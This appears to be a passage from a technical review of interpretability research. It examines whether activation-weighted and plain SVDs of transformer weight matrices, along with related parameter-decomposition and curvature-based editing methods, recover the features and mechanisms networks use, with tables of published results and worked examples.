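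Xue and Andrzejak (2026) developed the idea for the feed-forward matrices of the GPT-2 family in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. They call each rank-one part a "detector–effector unit", after its input and output directions. Finding the units requires only the weights, but measuring how much each unit contributes to the model's predictions also requires input data. Xue and Andrzejak report that their method is orders of magnitude more efficient than methods that train an auxiliary model, such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from recorded activations. An activation-weighted SVD would also avoid training an auxiliary model.

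*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the same approach to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Without using any images, the paper decomposes each attention head's value–output matrix, which determines what the head copies from one position to another. Weighting the decomposition by activations would require the second-moment matrix of the head's attention-weighted averages over positions, because the value–output matrix multiplies those averages. The unweighted decomposition could give a large singular value to a direction that rarely appears in them.

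### Which directions do known circuits use?

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested plain singular directions on tasks for which researchers had already traced GPT-2 Small's circuits, the sets of components that perform each task. They decomposed every attention and feed-forward matrix, gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few directions as possible. In the value–output and feed-forward matrices, a mask of zero replaces a direction's contribution with its contribution on a slightly altered prompt.

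In the first task, the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the second, it must name an end year later than a given start year. In the third, it must choose "he" or "she" to match a person's name.

| Task | Directions masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy before and after | Same prediction as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
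| Names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 79% → 70% | 77% |
| Years | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 33% |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 77% → 75% | 86% |

A small share of the directions preserves most of the behaviour on names and pronouns. The match on years was only 33 percent, but many different end years would be correct. The decomposition used no data, but masks trained on 1,000 to 2,000 prompts per task determined which directions to keep. Choosing the directions with the largest singular values, or at random, gave much higher KL divergence. In one head important for the names task, the 28th direction of the query–key matrix had a mask value of 0.97, while the first had 0.53 and mainly responded to the first token of any prompt.

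In the pronoun task, a large singular value and readable tokens do not guarantee that a direction distinguishes "he" from "she". The top direction of head 7 in layer 11 has a singular value of 22.07 and promotes "herself", "her" and "she". However, its average activation is 0.755 when the answer is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she", so it barely distinguishes the two, and its mask is almost zero. The top direction of head 9 in layer 10 also promotes feminine pronouns. Its singular value is only 9.15, but its average activation rises from −0.273 for "he" to 0.652 for "she", and its mask is 1.

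Would activation weighting have chosen better? From the published averages and standard deviations, we can compute each direction's contribution to the output energy on these prompts:

| Direction | Singular value | Output energy | Output energy after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 7 | 22.07 | 285 | 0.2 |
| Layer 10, head 9 | 9.15 | 21 | 18 |

The unhelpful direction still ranks first, by a factor of about 14, with the uncentred second-moment matrix C, but it ranks last with the covariance matrix because nearly all of its output is a constant. This constant may still be useful to the model despite the near-zero mask, because masking replaces the activation with one from a similar prompt, which leaves a constant almost unchanged.

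Ahmad and colleagues also intervened on the pronoun directions by replacing their activations with the averages for the opposite gender. At natural strength, this changed 83.5 percent of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7 percent of its "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the change raised these figures to 100 and 67 percent. The directions affect the output, but the model's choice of "she" must also depend on something the intervention left unchanged. The replacement values came from task prompts, so this test also used data.

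### When should singular vectors match features?

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why plain singular vectors should match features. They studied an attention head's query–key matrix Ω, which gives tokens r and s the attention score rᵀΩs. In their model, each token is a sum of feature vectors, and the head should attend to a pair of tokens only if r contains feature x₁ and s contains feature y₁.

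They prove that the trained Ω then has rank one. Its output-side singular vector u₁ is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁, where Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all the features that can appear in r, and the same holds for v₁ and y₁. If the features spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and u₁ points exactly along x₁. Otherwise, the two directions can differ.

For example, let the features be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X⁻¹x₁ is proportional to (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with x₁ and is perpendicular to x₂, so the singular vector responds to x₁ but not to x₂. In the earlier terms, the singular vector is a filter and the feature is its pattern. Multiplying the filter by Σ_X recovers the feature, just as C turns filters into patterns. For a rank-one matrix, the activation-weighted SVD and the plain SVD have the same filters up to length, so the gain here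 would come from computing the pattern, not from changing the decomposition.

Franco and colleagues checked the theory in toy models that learn their features and attention weights together. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs that the head had to recognise, every relevant feature aligned with a singular vector. During training, the relevant features became orthogonal to the others, which allowed several to align at once. When Franco and colleagues froze the features and made them about as uneven as their estimates for GPT-2, the average cosine stayed above 0.75, and multiplying by Σ_X improved it significantly. If a head has to recognise more features than it has dimensions, some features share singular vectors, though most singular vectors still align with a feature.

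Real models offer no list of true features to check against, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features, only a few terms of the sum

rᵀΩs = Σₖ σₖ(rᵀuₖ)(vₖᵀs)

should account for a head's preference for one token over the others. They tested this on the names task, using heads that earlier research had linked to it. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the head's full preference, and the number fell during training. This count can overstate sparsity, because positive and negative terms can cancel: if the terms are 5, 5, 5, −4, −4 and −4, the total is 3 and one term already exceeds it. A separate sparsity measure does not have this problem, and it showed the same trend. The sparsity disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values.

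The largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values, so the directions could be meaningful even where their ranking by singular value was not. The rotation test compares the singular vectors only with random directions. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may instead follow directions that many features share.

### How much of the output do plain directions cover?

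Manvi and Tajreen measured how much of a layer's output lies along its plain output directions, using 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2 and the language model Gemma-2-2B. They compared the SVD of the whole matrix with a "tiled" version, which splits the input columns into blocks and decomposes each block separately. The table gives the average share of output energy per direction, minus the tiny share of a random direction:

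| Layer | Down-projection, whole | Down-projection, tiled | Attention output, whole | Attention output, tiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 19.2% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 10.7% | 9.7% | 34.6% |
| 12 | 1.5% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 20.2% |
| 18 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 10.2% | 38.3% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 5.5% | 14.6% |

Manvi and Tajreen take this as evidence that a single SVD summarises the weights poorly, but the comparison favours tiling. Different tiles can yield nearly the same output direction, and its energy is then counted several times. The default settings give 36 directions for the down-projection and 8 for the attention output. The 8 attention-output directions have an average energy share of 38.3 percent, which adds up to more than 300 percent, so they must overlap heavily. The directions from the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their average share cannot exceed 2.8 percent for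 36 directions or 12.5 percent for 8.

Measured against those limits, the plain SVD does well. If Manvi and Tajreen used the default settings, its 36 directions hold between 43 and 58 percent of the down-projection's output energy, compared with 1.6 percent for 36 random perpendicular directions out of 2,304. For the attention output, 8 directions hold between 44 and 82 percent. Some of this energy may come from a constant part of the output, since they did not subtract the mean. They used Wikipedia text only to measure the energy, except for two other types of matrix, which they constructed using activations before decomposing them.

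The activation-weighted SVD would give the maximum energy that any 36 directions can capture. Manvi and Tajreen did not compute that maximum, and none of the experiments above compared plain singular vectors with activation-weighted ones.

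## Can a data-aware singular direction be read as a feature or a mechanism?

Weighting by C guarantees that each component accounts for a known amount of the layer's output. Calling a component a feature or a mechanism claims more. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, an essay that doubts whether every mechanism breaks down into features, takes a feature to be a direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. We can check that claim for a singular direction with four tests:

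- Naming: a person can say what the direction responds to.
- Removal: removing the direction changes one specific behaviour.
- Sparse interaction: the direction interacts with only a few directions in other layers.
- Recovery: in a network whose parts we already know, the method finds those parts.

A good name should help people predict what the network will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much an explanation improves people's predictions on new inputs. But plausible names are easy to find. *From Weights to Concepts* names plain singular vectors without using any data, so having a plausible name does not favour data-aware directions over plain ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders get similar scores on both kinds of network. Even a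 random network preserves some of the structure of its input text, so a direction can have a clear name without reflecting anything the network learned.

For the removal test, Barez and colleagues suggest a specificity score, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. They also recommend comparing with random components of the same size. Interventions can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that replacing the activations in a subspace can change behaviour as intended even though the network does not normally use that subspace for that behaviour.

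The test of sparse interaction involves more than one layer. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, define a model's features as the decomposition that gives the whole network the simplest causal graph, with the fewest connections. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) searches for such a decomposition using the singular vectors of the derivatives between adjacent layers. The method worked in toy models but not in language models.

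The recovery test has the clearest right answer, but only in toy networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether real networks have one true decomposition, since mechanisms in biology rarely have a single correct level of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes weights into candidate mechanisms, but concedes in a footnote that the existence of such mechanisms outside toy networks is a philosophical assumption.

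### The argument for data-aware directions

The argument has three premises:

1. A mechanism must do something on inputs that the network receives.
2. How a layer would respond to directions that never occur in its inputs is therefore not part of any mechanism.
3. The plain SVD includes these responses, and weighting by C discards them.

If all three are true, the activation-weighted SVD should describe a layer's mechanisms better than the plain one.

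The first two premises are widely shared. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weights have no effect on an input if they read only from directions perpendicular to its activations. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone do not specify which components the network uses on its data.

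We can prove the third premise. If two matrices W and W* give the same output on every input, then WS = W*S, so their weighted decompositions have the same singular values, output directions and patterns, even though their plain SVDs can differ greatly. In an earlier example, every input was a multiple of (1, 0), and all matrices with rows (3, 3t) and (4, 4t) gave the same outputs, so the weighted SVD is the same for every t. But for t = 1,000, the plain SVD has a singular value of about 5,000, with an input direction almost perpendicular to every input.

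In practice, however, "never occurs" means "does not occur in the calibration data", so a mechanism for Japanese could vanish from a decomposition calibrated on English text. Most real directions also have some energy, and weighting ranks them by how much output they produce. The premises justify ignoring inputs that never occur, but not ranking common inputs above rare ones.

The weighting also accounts only for the layer's output, which later layers may not use. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) expect components that match a network's mechanisms to leave out directions without activations and directions without downstream effects. Weighting by C addresses only the directions without activations, but a two-sided SVD can address both kinds.

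### Relevance without separation

Even if we accept all three premises, they support many other decompositions equally well. Take two components of the weighted SVD, σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ and σ₂u₂r₂ᵀ, and replace them with

½(σ₁u₁ + σ₂u₂)(r₁ + r₂)ᵀ and ½(σ₁u₁ − σ₂u₂)(r₁ − r₂)ᵀ.

The new parts have the same sum as the old ones. Their readings are still uncorrelated and equal in energy, and they depend on the data in the same way, so the argument from relevance applies to them too. But unless σ₁ = σ₂, their output directions are not perpendicular, and this is the only reason the SVD does not return them.

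The output directions of the weighted SVD are the principal components of the layer's output, as shown earlier, so they are always perpendicular and ordered by energy. We can read them as features only if we assume that features are perpendicular in the output, and we can treat the strongest as the most important only if we assume that importance follows energy. Barez and colleagues criticise principal component analysis on both points, arguing that features often overlap and that variance alone misses information that matters only in some contexts.

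### Two overlapping features

Suppose that a layer copies its input, so W is the identity, and that the input is always one of two features, f₁ = (1, 0) or f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Each occurs half the time. Then C = ½f₁f₁ᵀ + ½f₂f₂ᵀ, which has rows (0.68, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.32). Its eigenvectors are the normalised sum and difference of the features:

| Component | Output direction | Squared singular value | Pattern | Reading for f₁ | Reading for f₂ |
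|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (2, 1)/√5 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | (1, −2)/√5 | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.4) | 1 | −1 |

The leading direction has a cosine of 0.894 with both features, but its reading is 1 for every input, so it contains no information about which feature is present. Someone who compared it with f₁ alone might still consider it a good match. Truncating to rank one keeps 80 percent of the output energy but makes the layer output (0.8, 0.4) for every input.

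If f₁ and f₂ are the network's features, the weighted SVD fails the recovery test. It also fails the removal test, because removing the leading component changes the output by the same vector whichever feature is present. If we treat the outputs for f₁ and f₂ as two behaviours, the leading component's specificity is 0.5, compared with 1 for a component that affects only one behaviour.

To test for sparse interaction, suppose the next layer has one unit for each feature. The unit for f₁ has weights (1, −0.75), which give 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₂. The unit for f₂ has weights (0, 1.25), which give 0 for f₁ and 1 for f₂. Each of the two singular components then affects both units, which makes four connections in total, each of strength 0.5 or −0.5. Components that matched the features would need only two connections, each of strength 1.

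The components could still pass the naming test. If f₁ represents French text and f₂ represents German text, someone who had also seen English text might call the sum "foreign language" and the difference "French rather than German".

The data contain enough information to find the features. Adding the two patterns gives f₁, and subtracting them gives f₂. Each of these combinations is absent from half of the inputs, whereas both singular components are active on every input. C does not contain this information, because it records only average products of pairs of coordinates. Cao and colleagues add the missing information by giving each component a gate that switches it off on most tokens.

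Subtracting the mean does not recover the features either. The leading component points along the mean input, (0.8, 0.4), so centring removes it and leaves only the difference between the features. The direction of that difference tells the features apart, but its cosine is only 0.447 with f₁ and −0.447 with f₂. If each feature also appeared with a random sign, the mean would be zero, C would be unchanged, and centring would have no effect.

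### When the directions do match features

The weighted SVD can recover overlapping features if the layer separates them. Let W have rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the weights of the two units above. This layer sends f₁ to (1, 0) and f₂ to (0, 1). If f₁ occurs 60 percent of the time and f₂ the rest, the squared singular values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the two patterns point exactly along f₁ and f₂. The plain SVD of the same matrix has output directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which mix the features equally.

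More generally, suppose each input is a sum of features fⱼ with coefficients whose average pairwise products are zero. If the outputs Wfⱼ are mutually perpendicular and differ in average energy, the patterns are the features, up to length. Both conditions matter. If f₁ and f₂ occurred equally often in this example, the singular values would be equal and the directions would be arbitrary.

Sometimes the network itself uses the sum of two features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks with more features to store than dimensions. When two features tended to occur together and there was room for only one, the network stored their normalised sum and dropped the difference. The solutions most resembled principal component analysis when features were active at least half the time, and features did not merge this way when they were active at most about 5 percent of the time.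 Reading a weighted singular direction as something the network uses is therefore more plausible for features that often occur together than for rare ones.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs has at most min(d_in, d_out) singular components, but a network may represent many more features than that. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If features are rarely active together, the network can use these directions to represent them with little interference.

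Braun and colleagues give an example using a network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that represents five features in two dimensions. The first layer is a 2 × 5 matrix whose columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each column is the output direction for one feature, so the layer's known parts are five matrices, each with one nonzero column. They note that the SVD cannot recover these parts "even in principle", because it returns at most two components.

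We also cannot expect those two components to match two of the five features. If the features are equally common and equally strong, the output has the same energy in every direction, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. Even if one axis happens to line up with a feature, its component also responds to the other four, with strengths of 0.31 for two of them and −0.81 for the other two. Weighting by data does not help, because when there are more features than dimensions, no set of perpendicular axes can make every component respond to only one feature.

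Methods that aim to recover such features drop the requirement that directions be perpendicular. Braun and colleagues train components to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible active on each input. In the pentagon network, the learned columns had an average cosine of 0.998 with the true ones, but they were about 11 percent too short and training was brittle. Bushnaq and colleagues liken their later method to an SVD that has more components than the rank of the matrix and chooses them by their downstream effects. Cao and colleagues use 24,576 components for one GPT-2 Small matrix whose rank is at most 768, and an average of 32 are active per token.

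### Common features and important ones

Even when features are perpendicular, ranking by output energy favours common ones. Suppose one feature occurs on every tenth token and produces an output of length 1, while another occurs on one token in 10,000 and produces an output of length 10. Their average energies are 0.1 and 0.01, so the rare feature ranks lower despite its longer output. If it signals a dangerous request, someone who examines only the leading components could miss it.

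Energy can also mislead when features are equally common. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify inputs by two properties, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, and its final layer used them for the same kind of yes-or-no decision. But in the activations just before that layer, the easy property explained more than 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that, in similar experiments, adding easy properties pushed the hard one into later and later components.

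The final layer's weights could offset this imbalance, but with variances of 50 and 5 percent, they would have to amplify the hard property about 3.2 times as much as the easy one.

Choosing different calibration data can also change the ranking. If the rare feature occurs on one token in 100 in the new sample, its energy rises to 1 and it outranks the common feature. This helps someone who wants to know how a layer handles a particular kind of text, such as medical questions. It doesn't help anyone find an unknown feature, because they would not know which text to collect.

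Weighting by the loss avoids that problem. GFWSVD, for example, gives more weight to tokens where the loss is most sensitive, so a rare feature that matters on those tokens can rank higher without anyone having to look for it.

Neither remedy separates features that overlap. In the two-feature example, reweighting the data to give f₂ nine times the weight of f₁ turns the leading direction to within about 3 degrees of f₂. The second direction must be perpendicular to the first, so it matches f₁ poorly, with a cosine of only 0.77.

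### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq raise a more basic objection to finding features in activations. Activations are transformed inputs, so they contain patterns from the data that the network never uses. For example, a network might receive pairs (x, y) that all lie on a complicated curve but treat x and y as unrelated. Anyone studying its activations could discover the curve and mistake it for something the network had learned.

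The weighted SVD decomposes WS, so the weights still influence the result. How well this answers the objection depends on W. In another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, ten hidden neurons combine to approximate x², and the output matrix has a single row, w. Only the direction w matters downstream, but a principal component analysis of the hidden activations would probably miss it. The activation-weighted SVD of the output matrix recovers this direction because the matrix has rank one, and the filter of its only component is parallel to w.

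But the reply fails completely if W only rotates its inputs. WS then has the same singular values as S, and the decomposition is a rotated principal component analysis of the data. In the curve example, the leading component would be the direction in which the curve extends furthest, whatever the network did with x and y. The more evenly W stretches its inputs, the more the result depends on the data alone.

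The weights of one layer may also not be enough to show which features the network uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq consider activations for four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Later layers might read colour and shape separately, or they might use each object separately, and the activations would be the same in both cases. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn four object features, because only one is active at a time. The SVD can give colour and shape instead. For example, if colour contributes ±2 along one axis and shape ±1 along a perpendicular one, and all four objects are equally common, a layer that copies its input has C = diag(4, 1) and its components are colour and shape. These results depend on the assumption of sparsity in the autoencoder and of perpendicular directions in the SVD, and neither method checks which features the network uses.

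Gradients from later layers provide some of the missing information. Chughtai and Bushnaq list joint principal component analyses of activations and gradients among the methods that use more of the network's structure, and the two-sided SVD also uses both activations and gradients. In a reply to a comment, Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their examples are not a conclusive argument against starting from activations.

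A two-sided SVD would also fail on their most demanding example. In it, a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, and writes the results to a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. The output matrix W maps at least 30,000 dimensions of the neurons' activations to zero, so including it rules out many irrelevant directions. But any SVD of W, however weighted, has at most 10,000 components, too few to give each function its own.

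## What have direct tests of data-aware directions found?

Most direct tests so far have examined methods related to the activation-weighted SVD. In 2024, *The Local Interaction Basis* compared one closely related method with ordinary principal components. That method is now mostly of historical interest because researchers behind it have moved on to decompositions without perpendicular directions.

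### A basis from activations and gradients

The method gives each chosen layer new coordinates, working backwards from the last layer:

1. Subtract the mean activation, find the principal components, drop those with almost no variance and rescale the rest to variance one.
2. For every input, compute the derivative of each coordinate in the next layer with respect to each direction in this one. Stack the derivatives into one tall matrix and take its SVD.
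3. Rotate the rescaled activations onto the right singular vectors, drop directions with singular values near zero and multiply the others by their singular values.

The last layer has no next layer, so its coordinates are simply its principal components.

If a linear layer W connects the two sets of activations, Step 2 is a two-sided weighted SVD. The derivatives are then TWS for every input, where T is the matrix that gives the next layer its coordinates and S is a factor of the covariance matrix, so T takes the place of L_Bᵀ. If the next layer is the last one, T is only a rotation, and the new coordinates are the readings of the centred activation-weighted SVD, multiplied by their singular values. If there are nonlinear steps in between, the derivatives differ from input to input, and the SVD pools them.

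The paper first tested the basis on one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Earlier research had shown that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. A good basis should give each frequency its own directions. These are totals over five networks, which differed only in their random seeds:

| | Local Interaction Basis | Principal components |
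|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer directions that seem irrelevant to the output | 3 | about 14 |
| Leading directions dominated by one frequency (of 150) | 74 | 68 |
| The same, leaving out one unusual network (of 120) | 61 | 63 |

The gradients helped discard directions that the network did not use, but they did not reliably separate the frequencies. The paper also removed connections between directions in adjacent layers, weakest first, while keeping accuracy above 99.9 percent. The new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but fewer across the feed-forward layer in only three.

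The results were clearer for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The new basis needed fewer connections than principal components in every layer of all five networks. It also represented the distinction between animals and vehicles with a single direction in each layer, while principal components spread it over several. In the final layer, that direction alone ranked a random vehicle and a random animal correctly 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 94.6 percent for the network's full output.

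The paper tested this interpretation by setting the direction's value on each image to the average for the correct category, which raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. This shows that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles. The direction may also have other functions, since the category explained only 54 percent of the variance in its values.

In language models, the advantage of data-aware directions over principal components nearly disappeared. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, a token's position in the text explained about 97 percent of the variance along the first four data-aware directions, but principal components gave very similar results. Other directions, chosen at random, were not particularly interpretable in either basis. One direction responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern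 explained its moderate responses.

In both bases, 80 to 95 percent of the connections in GPT-2 Small could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis was slightly better in some layers, but the results were noisy. It was consistently better in the attention and feed-forward layers of a model with only a million parameters. The paper still describes the language-model result as negative, because even if the removable share rose from 80 to 90 percent, the remaining connections would be too dense for the intended analysis. It suggests that the method failed because language models have more features than dimensions. Two of its researchers, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun, later developed parameter decomposition, which allows for more features than dimensions.

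### Removing low-curvature weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC's two factors to separate memorised text from more general abilities. Let aⱼ be the eigenvectors of the input factor A, which equals C, with eigenvalues μⱼ. Let bᵢ be the eigenvectors of the gradient factor B, with eigenvalues λᵢ. The weights are then

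W = Σᵢⱼ (bᵢᵀWaⱼ) bᵢaⱼᵀ.

This sum pairs every aⱼ with every bᵢ, whereas an SVD pairs each input direction with one output direction. A square layer of width 4,096 therefore has about 16.8 million parts instead of 4,096. The directions come from the activations and gradients, and W supplies only the coefficients.

K-FAC estimates the curvature of the loss along bᵢaⱼᵀ as λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues keep the components of the weight matrix with the highest curvature, enough to account for a chosen share of the total estimated curvature, such as 60 percent, and remove the rest. The edited matrix can still have full rank.

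The rule ignores the size of each coefficient. In the quadratic approximation, removing one part raises the loss by ½λᵢμⱼ(bᵢᵀWaⱼ)². Removing a part with curvature 0.01 and coefficient 20 therefore raises the loss by 2, and removing one with curvature 1 and coefficient 1 raises it by 0.5, yet the rule removes the first part before the second. The rule is meant to remove directions that few inputs share, regardless of how much the loss rises. Averaged over a whole corpus, curvature is low for a direction that matters greatly for one memorised passage and high for a direction that many inputs use.

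Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They collected passages that the model could recite from training, gave it the first 64 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on famous historical quotations. BalancedSubnet, one of the methods they compared, is given examples of text to forget and learns from them which weights to remove.

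| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature parts removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Plain SVD truncated | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The plain SVD does about as well as the curvature method, although it doesn't use activations or gradients to find its directions. Merullo and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, but the curvature edit changed layers 23 to 25 and the SVD edit changed layer 21, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of directions. On the smaller OLMo-2 1B, the curvature edit left 27.7 percent of quotations intact, compared with 39.6 percent for the SVD edit, with similar perplexity.

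The comparison is closer for a vision transformer because both edits changed the same two layers. Merullo and colleagues trained it on ImageNet after giving a tenth of the images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. Both edits reduced recall of the memorised labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. After the curvature edit, the model gave the true label for 66.5 percent of those images, compared with 58.9 percent after the SVD edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent with the curvature edit and to 67.8 percent with the SVD edit. The data-aware directions did better here, although only the SVD edit reduced the rank of the matrices.

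The curvature edit affected other abilities of the 7B model very unevenly:

| Task | Accuracy kept, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

On one word problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for the rarest relations. It dropped by 78 percent for questions about companies' chief executives but barely changed for those about countries' largest cities. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorised arithmetic problems or uses narrow, specialised directions for precise calculation.

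The edit only partly meets the removal test. It suppresses recitation and spares logical reasoning, but it also damages arithmetic and factual recall. Because it removes a broad band of the spectrum, it provides no evidence that any single part has one function. It also does not test naming, sparse interaction or the recovery of known parts. ActSVD, introduced by Wei and colleagues in 2024, is further evidence that weighting a decomposition by chosen data can localise a behaviour.

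### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits W into parts that add up to W, chosen so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any given input. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than dimensions, as in the pentagon example.

The two overlapping features from the previous section show why this helps. The layer copies its input, which is always f₁ = (1, 0) or f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and it needs both singular components on every input. But the same identity matrix also equals

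f₁(1, −0.75) + f₂(0, 1.25),

where the row vectors are the weights of that example's two units, each of which responds to only one feature. One part is therefore enough for each input, and a method that minimises the number of parts in use will prefer this decomposition.

These methods use data to estimate how much each part matters on each input. In the first version, from 2025, Braun and colleagues used attributions, which estimate each part's effect on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues instead train a second network to predict a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every part at every token. If a part's importance is g, multiplying it by any number from g to 1 should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. During training, they test this with random multipliers and with multipliers that an optimiser chooses to damage the predictions most. This prevents two parts that cancel each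 other from both counting as unimportant, because removing only one would change the output.

In a test on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method used 9,972 of the 38,912 rank-one parts available, with an average of 205 per token. Separate SVDs of the same 24 matrices would give up to 18,432 components, so the method used fewer parts overall. Varying the number of available parts from half to four times the original barely changed the number used.

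For the naming test, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a part was important and one on which it was not, then asked the model to find the odd one out. After they excluded weak importances, the parts scored about as well as transcoders, which replace feed-forward layers with large sets of sparsely active units.

When the removal test used 20 optimisation steps to find the most damaging multipliers for supposedly unimportant parts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and it rose to 25 with 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but the current parts cannot be removed safely in every combination.

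In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tested a variant of parameter decomposition that looks only for the parts of a network used on chosen inputs. They started with a toy network in which full decomposition finds 100 mechanisms in the first matrix, one for each input feature. When they targeted three features, the method recovered exactly the three matching mechanisms in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

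Vigouroux and Sharkey then decomposed a 12-block language model on two lines of Python code, which the model completes as "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 parts, some of them specific to one completion. Removing these parts erased the completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. When they swapped the output directions in two pairs of parts, the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Swapping is a stricter test than removal because training does not optimise the parts for it. They acknowledge that these short, memorised completions are relatively easy targets.

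The control experiment shows a risk for any method calibrated on narrow data. A decomposition trained only on the two lines of code reproduced both completions, but removing its parts badly disrupted other text. Two prompts leave most input directions unconstrained. The successful version was also trained on ordinary text, with one extra part per matrix to absorb everything the target prompts did not use.

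The targeted parts were fairly reproducible. Two runs on the same prompts from different random starts gave very similar input directions. Full decompositions of the four-layer model agreed much less. Matching each part with its nearest counterpart from another run gave average cosines of only about 0.5. By the standard Eckart and Young proposed, this is a reason for caution about individual parts.

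### Structure across matrices

All these parts belong to single matrices, but a network may spread one computation over many matrices. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, studied small transformers trained to compute x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97. The paper tried to rebuild each trained model from a compressed version of ΔW, the change from its random initial weights, in three ways:

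- It truncated the SVD of each matrix's change separately.
- It flattened each matrix's change into a row, stacked the rows and truncated the SVD of the result.
- It treated all the weights as one long vector and found the principal components of that vector's path during training.

The table shows the average accuracy on the three tasks for the smallest and largest models. The original models scored about 99 percent.

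| Model and weight decay | Separate SVDs, rank 64 | Joint SVD, half rank | Path, 5 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million parameters, 0.1 | 67% | 1% | 97% |
| 0.3 million parameters, 1.0 | 4% | 1% | 97% |
| 2.2 million parameters, 0.1 | 74% | 3% | 97% |
| 2.2 million parameters, 1.0 | 8% | 11% | 99% |

Xu concludes that the learned algorithms lie in coordinated changes across all the matrices, which no decomposition of the final weights alone can find. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table. Each path component is a complete set of weights for the network, so a single component equal to the total change would rebuild the model perfectly, and it is unsurprising that only five were needed. The components also don't separate mechanisms, since removing any one of the critical ones destroyed performance on all three tasks. A separate problem is that the joint SVD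 relies on patterns shared among entries at the same position in different matrices, and those entries have no natural correspondence.

The separate SVDs may have failed because of the initial weights. With a step size of 0.001 and weight decay of 1.0, less than a billionth of the small model's initial weights W₀ remained after the about 25,000 steps it took to generalise. But ΔW = W − W₀ still contains all of −W₀, a full-rank random matrix, so truncating ΔW and adding W₀ back leaves some of the initial noise in the rebuilt weights.

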